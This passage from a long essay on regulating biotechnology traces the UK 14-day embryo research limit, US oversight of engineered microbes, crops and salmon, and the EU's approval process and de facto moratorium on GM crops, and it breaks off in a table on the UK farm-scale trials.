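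The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began licensing in 1991. The Act barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA and limited them to fewer than half of the other seats. Montgomery's commentary *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, written soon afterwards, called the Act the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable.

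The Act lets the HFEA decide which research projects to license but gives it no discretion over the time limit. Applicants must persuade the authority that their project serves a purpose on a statutory list, such as understanding miscarriage, and that it needs human embryos. The authority weighs the evidence, inspects the laboratory and can refuse. No licence can authorise anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the Act presumes happens by the end of day 14, not counting time in a freezer. Anyone who keeps an embryo longer risks up to ten years in prison.

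The recent laboratory study *Suppression of ERK signalling promotes pluripotent epiblast in the human blastocyst* shows what the licensing system requires in practice. The researchers needed HFEA licences, independent peer review and approval from a separate ethics committee, and the HFEA inspected their work several times. Couples who donated spare embryos could have counselling before they consented, and the researchers told them that every experiment would stop before day 14.

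### The American board that lapsed

An American committee had proposed the 14-day limit first. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare cautiously endorsed embryo research. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* reports that one of the board's conditions was that nobody should keep an embryo alive for more than 14 days or past the stage at which implantation ends.

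Federal rules required the board to review every IVF project before the department could fund it. The department let the board lapse in 1980 and did not replace it. No project could then be reviewed, so funding stopped, although no one had decided to ban it. This de facto moratorium lasted until 1993, when Congress removed the requirement. An expert panel for the National Institutes of Health supported the 14-day limit in 1994, but since 1996 Congress has forbidden federal spending on research that destroys embryos.

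As with recombinant DNA, American officials exercised control mainly through grants, so they gave up most of it when they withdrew the money. A privately funded laboratory could do work that would have been a crime in Britain, unless state law forbade it. Clinics had to report their results to the federal government each year, but *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences* describes a mostly hands-off approach until 2001, when the FDA claimed authority over some genetic techniques. British researchers accepted much stricter rules and received public money and legal protection.

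### A limit that nobody could reach

For a quarter of a century the 14-day rule prevented almost no experiments, because embryos in a dish died after about a week. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and the Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, then stopped. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* points out that the British researchers were obeying the law, while the Americans were respecting an international norm.

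Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts that the rule was ever a moral constraint. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she suggests that it may have been "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". She argues that scientists accepted the limit until it began to restrict them, and then asked for a longer one.

Warnock would have agreed with part of this, since she believed the legislation got through Parliament only because it set a definite number of days. The limit reassured MPs in 1990 about experiments that nobody could yet do, and in return researchers got permission for the work they could do. Smajdor's account explains less well why the New York team stopped, since no federal law required it to.

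### Should the limit move to 28 or 30 days?

Supporters of a longer limit call the third and fourth weeks of development a "black box". Researchers can study donated embryos for two weeks, and can sometimes obtain tissue from terminated pregnancies after about four, but they have very little material from the weeks between, when the heart and nervous system begin to form and some miscarriages and birth defects originate. pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026) mentions another use, testing whether medicines could harm a pregnancy. Drug companies now use animal embryos for this, but these do not always react as human ones do.

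The arguments for extending the limit were weaker when researchers first reached it. After a workshop that followed the 2016 experiments, Montgomery wrote that Parliament would want a much clearer scientific case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. He was by then a former chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023, and the HFEA followed in 2024.

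In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) went slightly further and proposed a maximum of 30 days. This would give researchers more scope to study how the neural tube closes. The tube becomes the brain and spinal cord, and it normally finishes closing at about four weeks. Applicants who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a limit of up to 30 days for their particular project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence.

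| Limit | What happens in the embryo | Place in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation | A new genetic combination forms | Three Warnock dissenters, who opposed all research |
| Day 5 | Implantation begins | Considered in 1982–84 |
| Day 11 | Implantation ends | Considered in 1982–84 |
| Day 14 | The primitive streak is about to appear | British law since 1990 |
| Day 21 | The nervous system has begun to form | Suggested to Warnock by a health board and a medical college |
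| Day 28 | The neural tube is closing | Dutch and HFEA recommendations |
| Day 30 | The neural tube has normally closed and organs are forming | Nuffield recommendation |

Warnock, who died in 2019, wanted to keep the 14-day limit. Smajdor points out that the people who promise benefits from a longer limit are the scientists who would gain from it, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. The campaign group Right To Life UK calls the 30-day proposal "macabre and deeply inhumane". It also complains that the 110 members of the public at the Nuffield Council's citizens' summit never voted on whether to scrap the existing limit.

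Cavaliere defends the 14-day limit because it was a compromise. She argues that a rule meant to respect people who think embryo research is wrong should not change just because research past 14 days has become possible and useful. If Parliament extends the limit as soon as scientists reach it, opponents may conclude that it was never a real limit, and the public may trust the next one less.

Her argument shows what Parliament has to justify if it revises a compromise, though it does not rule out revision. The 14-day limit was based on a change in the embryo, and that biology is the same as it was in 1984. Supporters of a longer limit have chosen 28 or 30 days mainly because of what researchers could learn by then. They can reply that Warnock's majority also weighed benefits, but they still have to explain why an embryo's claims do not become stronger once the streak appears. The Nuffield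 Council's project-by-project limits partly address this, because researchers would have to defend each extra day, but the law would lose some of the simplicity that Warnock prized.

### Embryos made without fertilisation

A rule that counts days from fertilisation cannot be applied as written to cloned embryos, because cloning replaces an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell and involves no fertilisation. In 2001 the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, argued that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the 1990 Act, and a High Court judge agreed. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Parliament had meant to protect live human embryos however they were made. Parliament broadened the definition of an embryo in 2008.

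Stem-cell-based embryo models are harder to classify. Researchers prompt stem cells to organise themselves into structures that resemble early embryos, some more closely than others. A model may start at the equivalent of day 5 or later and skip some stages, so its age in days is a poor guide to how far it has developed. It is unclear whether any existing model could grow into a baby, and testing this by putting one in a woman's womb would be unethical.

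Australian regulators reasoned by analogy. In 2020 they halted work on iBlastoids, embryo models made from reprogrammed skin cells, while they considered the law. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* reports that they decided iBlastoids were legally embryos. Their first licence, in 2022, allowed up to 117,010 models and required researchers to stop before day 14 or at signs of the primitive streak.

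British scientists returned to self-governance in 2024, when PET and researchers at Cambridge published a voluntary code for research on stem-cell-based embryo models. Under the code, a committee reviews each project and its time limit. PET's article *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) describes an ethical framework for this research proposed by the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues. Regulators must now decide which features of an embryo made it worth protecting.

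The HFEA wants Parliament to update the law. Its briefing for a Lords debate in June 2026, *House of Lords debate* (2026), described much of the 1990 Act as still fit for purpose but other parts as increasingly out of date. The authority cannot lengthen the time limit itself, because the limit is in the statute. Until Parliament amends the Act, a researcher in Britain who keeps an embryo beyond 14 days commits a crime.

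## GM crops in the United States: does the product differ?

In 1978 NIH gave its director the power to make exceptions to its ban on releasing engineered organisms. In September 1982 two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked permission to release bacteria they had altered so that they no longer triggered frost. Water on a leaf can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing unless something gives ice crystals a place to start, as certain common leaf bacteria do. Lindow and Panopoulos wanted to spray the altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans, hoping these would displace the natural kind.

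### A laboratory committee and an open field

The request went to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had set up to decide how much containment laboratory experiments needed. Members worried about the number of sites, the limited information and the possible effect on rainfall. They voted in favour by seven to five, with two abstentions, and the director asked for further consideration. The applicants cut the number of sites from six to one, and in April 1983 the committee approved the plan by 19 votes to none. NIH had already approved two releases of engineered plants, but practical problems stopped both, so the frost bacteria would be the first engineered organisms released outdoors.

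The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with two other organisations and two individuals. A district judge halted the experiment in May 1984, about a week before it was due to start. In February 1985 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld that part of the order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote the opinion, had also written the Calvert Cliffs ruling against the Atomic Energy Commission.

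The judges found that NIH's whole recorded discussion of whether the bacteria might spread was one sentence, copied almost word for word from the applicants' proposal. According to that sentence, insects or wind might carry some bacteria away, but only in small numbers, and natural processes would limit their survival. Nobody had asked what the survivors might do, although NIH had warned in its own 1976 environmental study that a dangerous organism might find a niche and multiply, and that stopping the experiments would not then stop the organism.

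The committee had asked its usual question, how many microbes would escape, and in a laboratory a small number is reassuring. In a field test, the scientists wanted the bacteria to get out and thrive, so the risk depended on ecology, which few committee members had studied. The district judge had forbidden all releases, but the appeals court instead told NIH to study this one properly.

NIH also had no authority over private companies. In June 1985 a judge ruled that NIH could review their release proposals but did not have to, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company developing the same kind of bacteria, went instead to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which classed the bacteria as a pesticide because they were meant to displace harmful microbes. In March 1986 a federal court held that EPA's permit complied with the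 pesticide law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). EPA then learned that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its own roof, so it suspended the permit and fined the company.

The company finally sprayed a strawberry plot in April 1987, and Lindow treated his potatoes days later. Vandals damaged both sites. The bacteria reduced frost damage and barely spread, but the engineered strain never reached the market. Other researchers had planted engineered tobacco outdoors before these trials.

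### No new law

The lawsuit showed officials that they needed to settle who reviewed what. Congressional hearings concluded that existing statutes were adequate but needed clarifying. In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among three agencies. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) would oversee plant health, the EPA pesticides and the FDA food. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* (Wolt and Wolf, 2018) quotes a description of the approach as "minimalist", with the burden on whoever wanted to regulate.

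The Framework also settled, at least on paper, what should trigger review. A process-based rule covers a plant because of how it was made. NIH's guidelines were process-based, since they applied to any experiment that spliced DNA. A product-based rule covers a plant because of what it is or does, for example because it kills insects. The Framework adopted the product-based principle on the grounds that a breeder and a genetic engineer can sometimes produce the same trait, and if the trait causes the harm, the method should not matter.

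If followed strictly, that principle would have extended regulation to many plants that nobody had ever reviewed. For decades breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals and kept the useful mutants. Wolt and Wolf report that officials in the 1980s worried about regulating these plants too. The agencies avoided this by writing rules that in practice applied mainly to engineered plants. Under a 1992 update, they were to regulate only risks that were "real and significant rather than hypothetical or remote".

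### One maize plant, three questions

Bayer's MON 95275 is a maize engineered to resist corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat the plant's roots. Each agency asks a different question about a plant like this.

| Agency | Question | Main evidence | If the answer is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA | Is the plant a greater plant-pest risk than ordinary maize? | The inserted DNA, field trials, comparison with the unmodified plant | It stays under permits that control planting and movement |
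| EPA | Does the insecticide inside the plant cause unreasonable harm? | Toxicity and digestion tests, effects on other insects | Nobody may sell the seed as a pest-resistant crop |
| FDA | Is food from the plant adulterated? | Comparison with ordinary maize, which developers submit voluntarily | The FDA can have the food seized |

USDA asked whether an engineered crop could be a plant pest, which sounds strange because maize does not attack other plants. The agency was using 1912 and 1957 laws against pests and diseases, so it needed a link between the crop and a pest. It found one in *Agrobacterium*, the soil bacterium that most engineers used to move genes, which causes tumours in plants by inserting its own DNA. Under USDA's 1987 rule, an engineered organism came under review if the source of the new DNA, the recipient or the carrier was a plant pest. The agency then presumed a risk until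 the developer showed otherwise.

Developers have been able to petition for release from these rules since the 1990s. In July 2025, USDA published Bayer's petition for an insect-resistant maize, with a draft risk assessment, for comment. USDA found the maize "unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than the unmodified comparator", as quoted in the National Law Review, and stopped regulating it in March 2026. It relied on Bayer's data, other scientific evidence and public comments, according to *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Insect Resistance* (2026), from its plant-health service, APHIS.

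EPA regulates the insecticidal substance, not the maize plant. Farmers had long sprayed crops with insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) before engineers moved the genes for them into plants, so EPA can ask much the same questions about a protein inside a leaf as about one in a spray tank. If the maize instead tolerates a weedkiller, EPA evaluates the extra exposure to the weedkiller but does not regulate the plant.

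The food law that the FDA enforces makes sellers responsible for the safety of their food. A food is adulterated if it contains an added substance that may make it harmful, but the government normally can't act until the food is on sale. Companies need permission in advance for a new food additive, but not for a substance that experts generally recognise as safe. Engineered food therefore needed review before sale only if the FDA treated what the new gene added as a food additive.

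### Substantial equivalence

In a May 1992 policy on foods from new plant varieties, the FDA presumed that the added DNA itself was safe, since all food contains DNA, and that most of the proteins developers were likely to add resembled ones people already ate. It would require formal approval only where a food's characteristics raised a real safety question. Otherwise, it invited companies to consult it before selling.

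Some FDA staff had objected to the draft policy. In a memorandum that emerged in a later lawsuit, Linda Kahl, a compliance officer, complained that it forced the conclusion that engineering and ordinary breeding were no different, when the agency's experts thought they carried different risks. In 2000 a federal judge upheld the policy, deferring to the agency's reading of its statute. The FDA proposed requiring notice before sale in 2001 but never completed the rule. It reaffirmed the voluntary system in February 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

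In 1993 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, gave the comparison a name, "substantial equivalence". Henry Miller, who had run the FDA's biotechnology office, later wrote that the term came from the agency's rules for medical devices, which allow a new device onto the market if it closely resembles an old one. Applied to food, the test works in steps:

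1. The developer picks a comparator, usually the parent variety, and grows both plants under the same conditions.
2. Chemists measure the main nutrients and any toxins that the species naturally makes, such as the bitter alkaloids in potatoes.
3. If nothing differs beyond normal variation, regulators treat the new food like the old one.
4. If the foods match except for a known difference, such as one new protein, the tests concentrate on that difference. Toxicologists ask whether the protein resembles known poisons or allergens and how quickly stomach fluid destroys it.
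5. If there is no close comparator, regulators must assess the food on its own merits.

The first whole engineered food the FDA reviewed was the Flavr Savr tomato, made by the Californian company Calgene. Calgene had inserted a reversed copy of a tomato gene to suppress an enzyme that softens the ripe fruit. The tomato's levels of vitamins and of its natural toxin, tomatine, stayed within the normal range. The clearest difference was a second added gene, which made plant cells resistant to the antibiotic kanamycin. Calgene had used it to identify the cells that had taken up the new DNA. FDA reviewers therefore asked whether the enzyme made by this gene could stop kanamycin from working in a patient who ate the tomato, and whether gut bacteria could pick up the gene. They concluded that neither was a significant risk.

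Some rats in one of Calgene's feeding studies developed small stomach lesions. FDA reviewers asked for more information and eventually decided that the tomato was not the cause. In May 1994 the FDA concluded that the tomato was as safe as other tomatoes and approved the enzyme as a food additive, as Calgene had requested. The agency did not expect to examine later crops as thoroughly. Calgene had volunteered for more scrutiny than the policy required, so its case was a poor guide to later ones.

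### Is equivalence a scientific finding?

In October 1999 three British critics of the system, Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer, attacked the test in a *Nature* article called *Beyond 'substantial equivalence'*. They pointed out that nobody had defined how large a difference had to be before two foods stopped being equivalent. They called substantial equivalence a "pseudo-scientific concept", a commercial and political judgement that gave companies a reason not to do toxicological tests.

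Their main example was a soya bean that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. Farmers buy it so that they can spray the crop, and spraying can change the beans' chemistry. The company analysed beans from unsprayed plants, so its comparison did not cover the crop as farmers would grow it.

Millstone and his colleagues wanted governments to test engineered foods as they test additives and pesticides. Toxicologists feed animals increasing amounts, find the largest dose that does no harm and usually divide it by 100 to set a safe human intake. This works for a sweetener, but a rat cannot eat more than a diet made up entirely of maize. Even if that diet proved harmless, dividing by 100 would limit people to a diet of about 1 per cent maize. Millstone's group thought companies had resisted additive-style testing partly for this reason.

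Peter Kearns of the OECD and Paul Mayers of Health Canada replied in the same journal that the critics had misunderstood the test's purpose. Regulators used equivalence to find the differences that needed study and did not treat it as a safety verdict. Other scientists answered that nobody had put ordinary crops through the tests the critics proposed, although conventional potatoes and celery have occasionally contained harmful levels of natural toxins.

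Both sides had a point, because regulators used "substantial equivalence" in two ways. It is a sensible method for deciding what to test, and the rat's diet shows why the additive tests are a bad substitute. When used as a conclusion, though, it hides the choice of which few dozen compounds to measure and how much variation to call normal. In 2000, an expert consultation for the United Nations food and health agencies accepted much of this, describing substantial equivalence as a starting point for assessing safety and not an assessment in itself.

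The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed more than 900 studies for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). The committee found no substantiated evidence that foods from the engineered crops then on sale were riskier to health than their conventional counterparts. It also compared long-term disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not, and found no pattern suggesting harm. The committee acknowledged that such comparisons would miss subtle effects and that many of the animal studies were small. Most of the crops were engineered for insect resistance or herbicide tolerance, so the findings are much weaker evidence about plants with unusual new chemistry.

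The committee then proposed that regulators instead review any new variety, engineered or conventionally bred, whose characteristics were both novel and potentially hazardous. New laboratory methods can compare thousands of molecules at once, and a plant whose profile fell within the range of varieties already in use would need no further testing. This would meet much of Millstone's complaint about undefined differences, though someone would still have to decide which range counts as normal. Scientists' confidence did not much reassure the public. In a 2015 survey that Wolt and Wolf cite, 88 per cent of scientists thought engineered foods were safe, compared with 37 per cent of the public.

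### Maize for animals only

In 1998 EPA registered StarLink, a Bt maize. Its insecticidal protein, Cry9C, withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated stomach fluid, as some food allergens do. EPA could not tell whether the protein would cause allergies, so it approved the maize for animal feed and industrial use but not for people.

This looked like an ordinary solution under pesticide law, because EPA often permits a chemical on one crop and forbids it on another. But a farmer can keep a chemical in its drum, while maize pollen blows into the next field and grain merchants mix many farms' harvests in the same silo. Growers were supposed to leave a 660-foot buffer and keep the harvest separate, but some later said that nobody had told them.

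In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells, and other companies recalled some 300 products. Farmers had planted the variety on less than 0.5 per cent of the country's maize land. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from people who reported reactions after eating maize products, and found no antibodies to Cry9C. The test could not completely rule out an allergy. Aventis gave up its registration, and EPA stopped approving such crops for animal feed alone.

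EPA asked a good question about StarLink and was told, honestly, that nobody knew the answer. It failed on the fifth part of a regulatory question, the consequence, because it borrowed a pesticide-law restriction that the grain trade could not carry out.

### Two grasses

USDA's trigger failed in a different way. Scotts, the lawn-care company, developed a glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass for golf courses. Its engineers shot the new DNA into the cells on tiny metal particles, but the tolerance gene came from a strain of *Agrobacterium*, so USDA regulated the grass. In 2003 the grass escaped from a trial in Oregon, and government scientists found that its pollen had fertilised other grass as far as 21 kilometres away. Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty in 2007, and USDA continued to regulate the grass until 2017.

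Scotts then gave Kentucky bluegrass, a common lawn grass, the same kind of weedkiller tolerance, using the same method but taking all the new DNA from other plants. In 2011 USDA confirmed that it had no authority to review the bluegrass, because no plant pest had been involved. Scotts could therefore develop it without asking USDA, even though the company's earlier weedkiller-tolerant grass, which spreads by wind, had escaped from a trial.

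Congress had given USDA a second power in 2000, over "noxious weeds", which it defined to include plants that harm the environment or public health. But USDA's weed rules list whole species or varieties and treat engineered and ordinary plants identically. To control Scotts' grass this way, officials would have had to list Kentucky bluegrass, which grows on lawns all over the country, as a noxious weed.

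No agency asked about some other harms, such as the sales that organic and conventional farmers lose if pollen from an engineered crop reaches their fields. Growers of ordinary alfalfa sued over this, and in 2010 the Supreme Court accepted that the risk gave them the right to sue. A lower court had already made USDA prepare a full environmental study, which drew 135,000 comments. In 2011 the agency released the engineered alfalfa anyway. In 2013 an appeals court agreed that once USDA found the plant was not a pest, the agency had no power to restrict it.

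### A drug file for a fish

The Framework had not clearly specified who would review engineered animals, which delayed the review of AquaBounty's salmon. The company's scientists produced the founding fish in 1989, and in 1995 AquaBounty opened an investigational drug file with the FDA. The companion article to *Fishy business* (2016), on UC Davis' livestock website, quotes former AquaBounty chief executive Ron Stotish, who described the 1995 filing as "well in advance of any clear regulatory paradigm". AquaBounty submitted its first regulatory study in 2001, but the FDA did not publish guidance on engineered animals until 2009.

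When the FDA approved the salmon in November 2015, 20 years after the file opened, AquaBounty had spent more than $60 million. In January 2016 the FDA blocked imports of the fish because a senator from Alaska, which has a large wild salmon fishery, had inserted a demand for labelling rules into a budget law. That December, with the ban still in force, the FDA billed the company $113,000 for its annual fee as the maker of an approved animal drug. American customers could not buy the salmon until 2021.

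UC Davis lists complaints from both sides. Developers objected that some tests had no agreed pass mark. A company had to measure the allergens that salmon naturally contain, for instance, although nobody had established how much they vary or what level is tolerable. Opponents objected that the company ran its own safety studies and that the FDA did not consider ethical or economic effects. The drug category did not cause all of the delay, since the politics of salmon fishing would have affected a review at any agency. But AquaBounty spent 14 of the 20 years generating evidence for a test that the FDA had not yet explained.

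### The 2020 rule

USDA officials knew that their trigger for regulation was both too wide and too narrow. In 2008 they proposed adding noxious weeds to it, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the plan seven years later. They tried again in January 2017, warning that harmful plants engineered without plant-pest material "may entirely escape regulation". They received 203 comments and withdrew that proposal within ten months.

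By then gene editing had widened the gap. Tools such as CRISPR can delete or change a few letters of a plant's own DNA and leave nothing foreign behind. USDA's third attempt, the SECURE rule, became final in May 2020. It exempted plants with certain small changes that a breeder could have achieved, and plants whose combination of crop, trait and biological mechanism USDA had already cleared. For other plants, USDA reviewed whether the new trait could plausibly create a plant-pest risk. APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)* describes this as focusing on an organism's properties rather than the method used to produce it.

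Developers could decide for themselves whether they were exempt, and could ask USDA to confirm it. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, predicted that most engineered and edited plants would escape oversight. Grain merchants feared trouble with foreign buyers who wanted to know what was in a shipment. USDA reported that reviews took about 41 days on average. It also reported that many applicants were small or medium-sized firms, which suggests that the cost of the old system had kept some of them out.

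Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck the rule down in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack*. He rejected the claim that the statute forced USDA to use its weed powers, but objected that the agency had spent years explaining why its approach to weeds was inadequate, then kept it and said it had "functioned well". He also faulted USDA for not analysing conflicting evidence about the breeding exemption, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. He left earlier decisions in place, including exemptions for at least 99 plants.

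The ruling restored the rules that USDA had been trying to replace since 2004. Those rules use the old plant-pest trigger and have no test for weeds, even though the groups won on an argument about weeds. An edited plant with no pest DNA can again fall outside the rules, whereas an insect-resistant maize made with *Agrobacterium* needs a petition.

USDA has since narrowed its part in the review. APHIS (2025) announced that it would first decide whether a plant was a pest and, if not, end the review because it had no jurisdiction. APHIS cleared Bayer's maize this way, and the published record consisted of the decision, a plant-pest assessment and replies to comments. The alfalfa growers had used environmental law to make USDA consider wider effects, which will be harder if the agency says it has no discretion.

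Officials are also considering whether to stop distinguishing engineered plants from other plants. In a May notice (Federal Register, 2026), USDA wrote that decades of reviews had not revealed materially different risks in engineered plants and microbes. It asked whether ordinary plant-pest rules could cover them, and received 1,153 comments. That would be a fully product-based system, but it would still assess only pest risks.

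A more modest change is closer to taking effect. *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 USDA sent the White House an interim rule that would exempt plants and microbes that EPA already regulates. According to APHIS slides, a decision on one product would also cover later versions, so developers would not need a new petition each time they inserted the same gene. Under such a rule, the maker of a maize like Bayer's could sell it to farmers after answering EPA's question and, if it chose to consult the FDA, the FDA's. In November 2026 USDA was still working through petitions one by one. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes the latest, for another engineered maize.

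## GM crops in Europe: does the process matter?

American officials regulated GM crops under existing statutes and tried, in principle, to ignore how a plant had been made. In 1990 the governments of the European Communities, which became the European Union (EU), wrote a new law for engineered organisms. It required developers to get permission if they had used genetic modification, whatever the resulting plant was like.

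### Case by case and step by step

*Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) applied to any organism whose genetic material had changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Ministers listed the techniques that counted, starting with recombinant DNA. They exempted mutagenesis, the breeding of mutants with radiation or chemicals, explaining in the preamble that some techniques had a long record of safe use. A plant bred this way needed no approval, even if it had hundreds of random mutations.

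The ministers said they were acting because living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, perhaps with irreversible effects, and because different national rules would obstruct trade. Denmark had already restricted releases in 1986, while other countries had no specific law.

A developer had to move outdoors "step by step", from the greenhouse to a small plot to larger trials, and could take each step only if the results of the last one justified it. This extended the Asilomar idea of matching containment to risk by reducing containment in stages. Officials also judged each release "case by case", using a dossier whose headings included the scientist's qualifications, the distance from drinking water, the chance that genes would spread to other plants, and plans for destroying the crop in an emergency.

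The directive told officials to consent only when satisfied that a release would be safe for health and the environment. It didn't define how safe, or compared with what. That mattered because the officials of one country were meant to decide for all of them:

1. A company sends its dossier to the authority in one member state, which has 90 days to reject it or support it.
2. The other states have 60 days to object, with reasons. If none does, the company may sell the product throughout the Community.
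3. If a state objects and the authorities cannot agree, the European Commission, the Community's executive, proposes a decision to a committee of member states.
4. If the committee does not support the proposal, it goes to the Council of ministers. If the Council fails to act within three months, the Commission adopts its own proposal.

The European Commission's *Report on the Review of Directive 90/220/EEC* (1996) counted 747 notified field experiments and 16 applications to sell products. No product had reached the market by the ordinary route, without objections. National authorities repeated one another's assessments, often with different criteria, because ministers had never specified which risks the assessment covered. Officials had no independent scientific committee to settle their disagreements.

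### The maize that most ministers opposed

Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss company, applied through France to sell a maize that made an insect-killing Bt protein. The plant also carried a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin, left over from its development. France supported the application, but other states objected. British government scientists worried that bacteria in the guts of livestock might pick up the resistance gene. The FDA had judged a similar risk from Calgene's tomato insignificant, but in Europe the application had to satisfy 15 governments.

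In June 1996 most environment ministers spoke against licensing a GM maize, according to European Voice (1996). The Commission could still approve it unless all 15 states voted against it, which set off an argument about a "democratic deficit". After Austria sent in new evidence, the Commission asked three scientific committees to reassess the maize. In November they had still not reached a firm opinion, and European Voice reported that American ships carrying some GM maize were due within weeks. The committees found no reason to refuse, and the Commission approved the maize on 18 December. France issued the formal consent on 5 February 1997, a British minister later told Parliament (Hansard, 1998).

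Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned the maize anyway, using a clause that let a state act provisionally if it had grounds to think an approved product was risky. The Commission's scientific advisers found these grounds unjustified, so the Commission proposed repealing the bans. BioWorld reported that the environment ministers "simply glanced at the matter" when the proposals on Austria and Luxembourg reached them.

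It was a bad time to ask Europeans to trust official advice on food. On 20 March 1996, three months before the ministers discussed the maize, the British health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that a new and fatal brain disease in ten young people was probably linked to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). The British government had insisted for years that British beef was safe. Cattle had caught BSE from feed containing the remains of other animals, and the new maize was also meant for animal feed.

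BSE explains only part of the resistance. Austria found no case in its own cattle until 2001, yet in April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, roughly a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming.

### A halt that nobody formally ordered

The Commission approved a few more products, and the last live plants among them were two carnations in October 1998, according to a chronology that the campaign group GMWatch reposted in *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004). France withheld its signature from two oilseed rapes that the Commission had approved. British shoppers were also turning away from GM ingredients. Marks & Spencer dropped them in March 1999, and Sainsbury's, Safeway and Tesco followed, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*.

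In May 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that monarch butterfly caterpillars had died after eating leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen. Later field studies found that caterpillars rarely encountered enough pollen from the main commercial varieties to harm them. The exception was Ciba-Geigy's maize, whose pollen was toxic at densities found in fields. When European regulators reviewed that maize for approval, they had focused mostly on its antibiotic-resistance gene.

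Environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 and agreed to amend the directive, widening the assessment to include indirect and delayed effects (Hansard, 1999). Two groups of countries added declarations. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Seven others, including Germany and Austria, promised not to approve any GM product until someone had demonstrated that it would not harm health or the environment.

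Legislators met the first group's demand by passing a law in 2003. No experiment could have met the second group's demand, taken literally, because no finite set of tests proves the absence of harm. The halt could end because the countries that blocked approvals had asked for something achievable. Their demand had little to do with whether the crops were safe, so new evidence of safety would not have ended the halt.

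The moratorium was de facto, resting on five governments' declaration that they would block approvals and on the Commission's choice not to challenge them. The 15 states had 87 weighted votes, and a proposal needed 62. The five countries held 30, which left 57, so the ministers could not approve a crop without the support of at least one of them. But the five could not force the Commission to give up, because the directive required it to adopt its own proposal if the ministers failed to act. The Commission had been accused of overruling elected governments when it used that power for the maize, and it now let applications sit.

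### What happens to the weeds?

Britain worried that GM crops might harm farmland birds, a risk the dossiers barely covered. Most of the GM crops that companies wanted to sell there tolerated a broad-spectrum weedkiller, which kills nearly every other plant in the field. Skylarks, corn buntings and other farmland birds had been declining for decades as farming intensified, and many of them eat weed seeds or the insects that live on weeds. In 1998 English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, asked for a delay to find out whether these crops would worsen the decline.

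The industry agreed not to grow GM crops commercially during the Farm Scale Evaluations, which the British government paid for. The evaluations began with a pilot in 1999 and published their last main results in 2005. Unlike the wider European halt, this moratorium was tied to a stated question that ecologists could answer in a few years.

The researchers studied beet, maize, and spring- and winter-sown oilseed rape, with roughly 60 to 70 fields for each crop and more than 250 in all. They split each field in two and randomly chose which half to sow with the GM variety. The farmer managed the conventional half as usual and sprayed the GM half with the weedkiller it was engineered to tolerate. Because both halves had the same soil, weather and history, the researchers could attribute a consistent difference to the crop and its management. They expressed each result as a ratio, the count in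 the GM half divided by the count in the conventional half, and calculated that 60 fields would usually be enough to detect a difference of 50 per cent.

Birds range over many fields, so the researchers would have learned little by counting them in half of one. They counted weeds, fallen seeds, insects, spiders and slugs instead, and inferred the effect on birds from their food supply. Protesters were also a practical problem. In July 1999 Greenpeace activists led by Lord Melchett cut down part of a maize trial in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage.

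| Crop | Weeds in the GM half | Bees and butterflies in the GM half |
|---|---|---|
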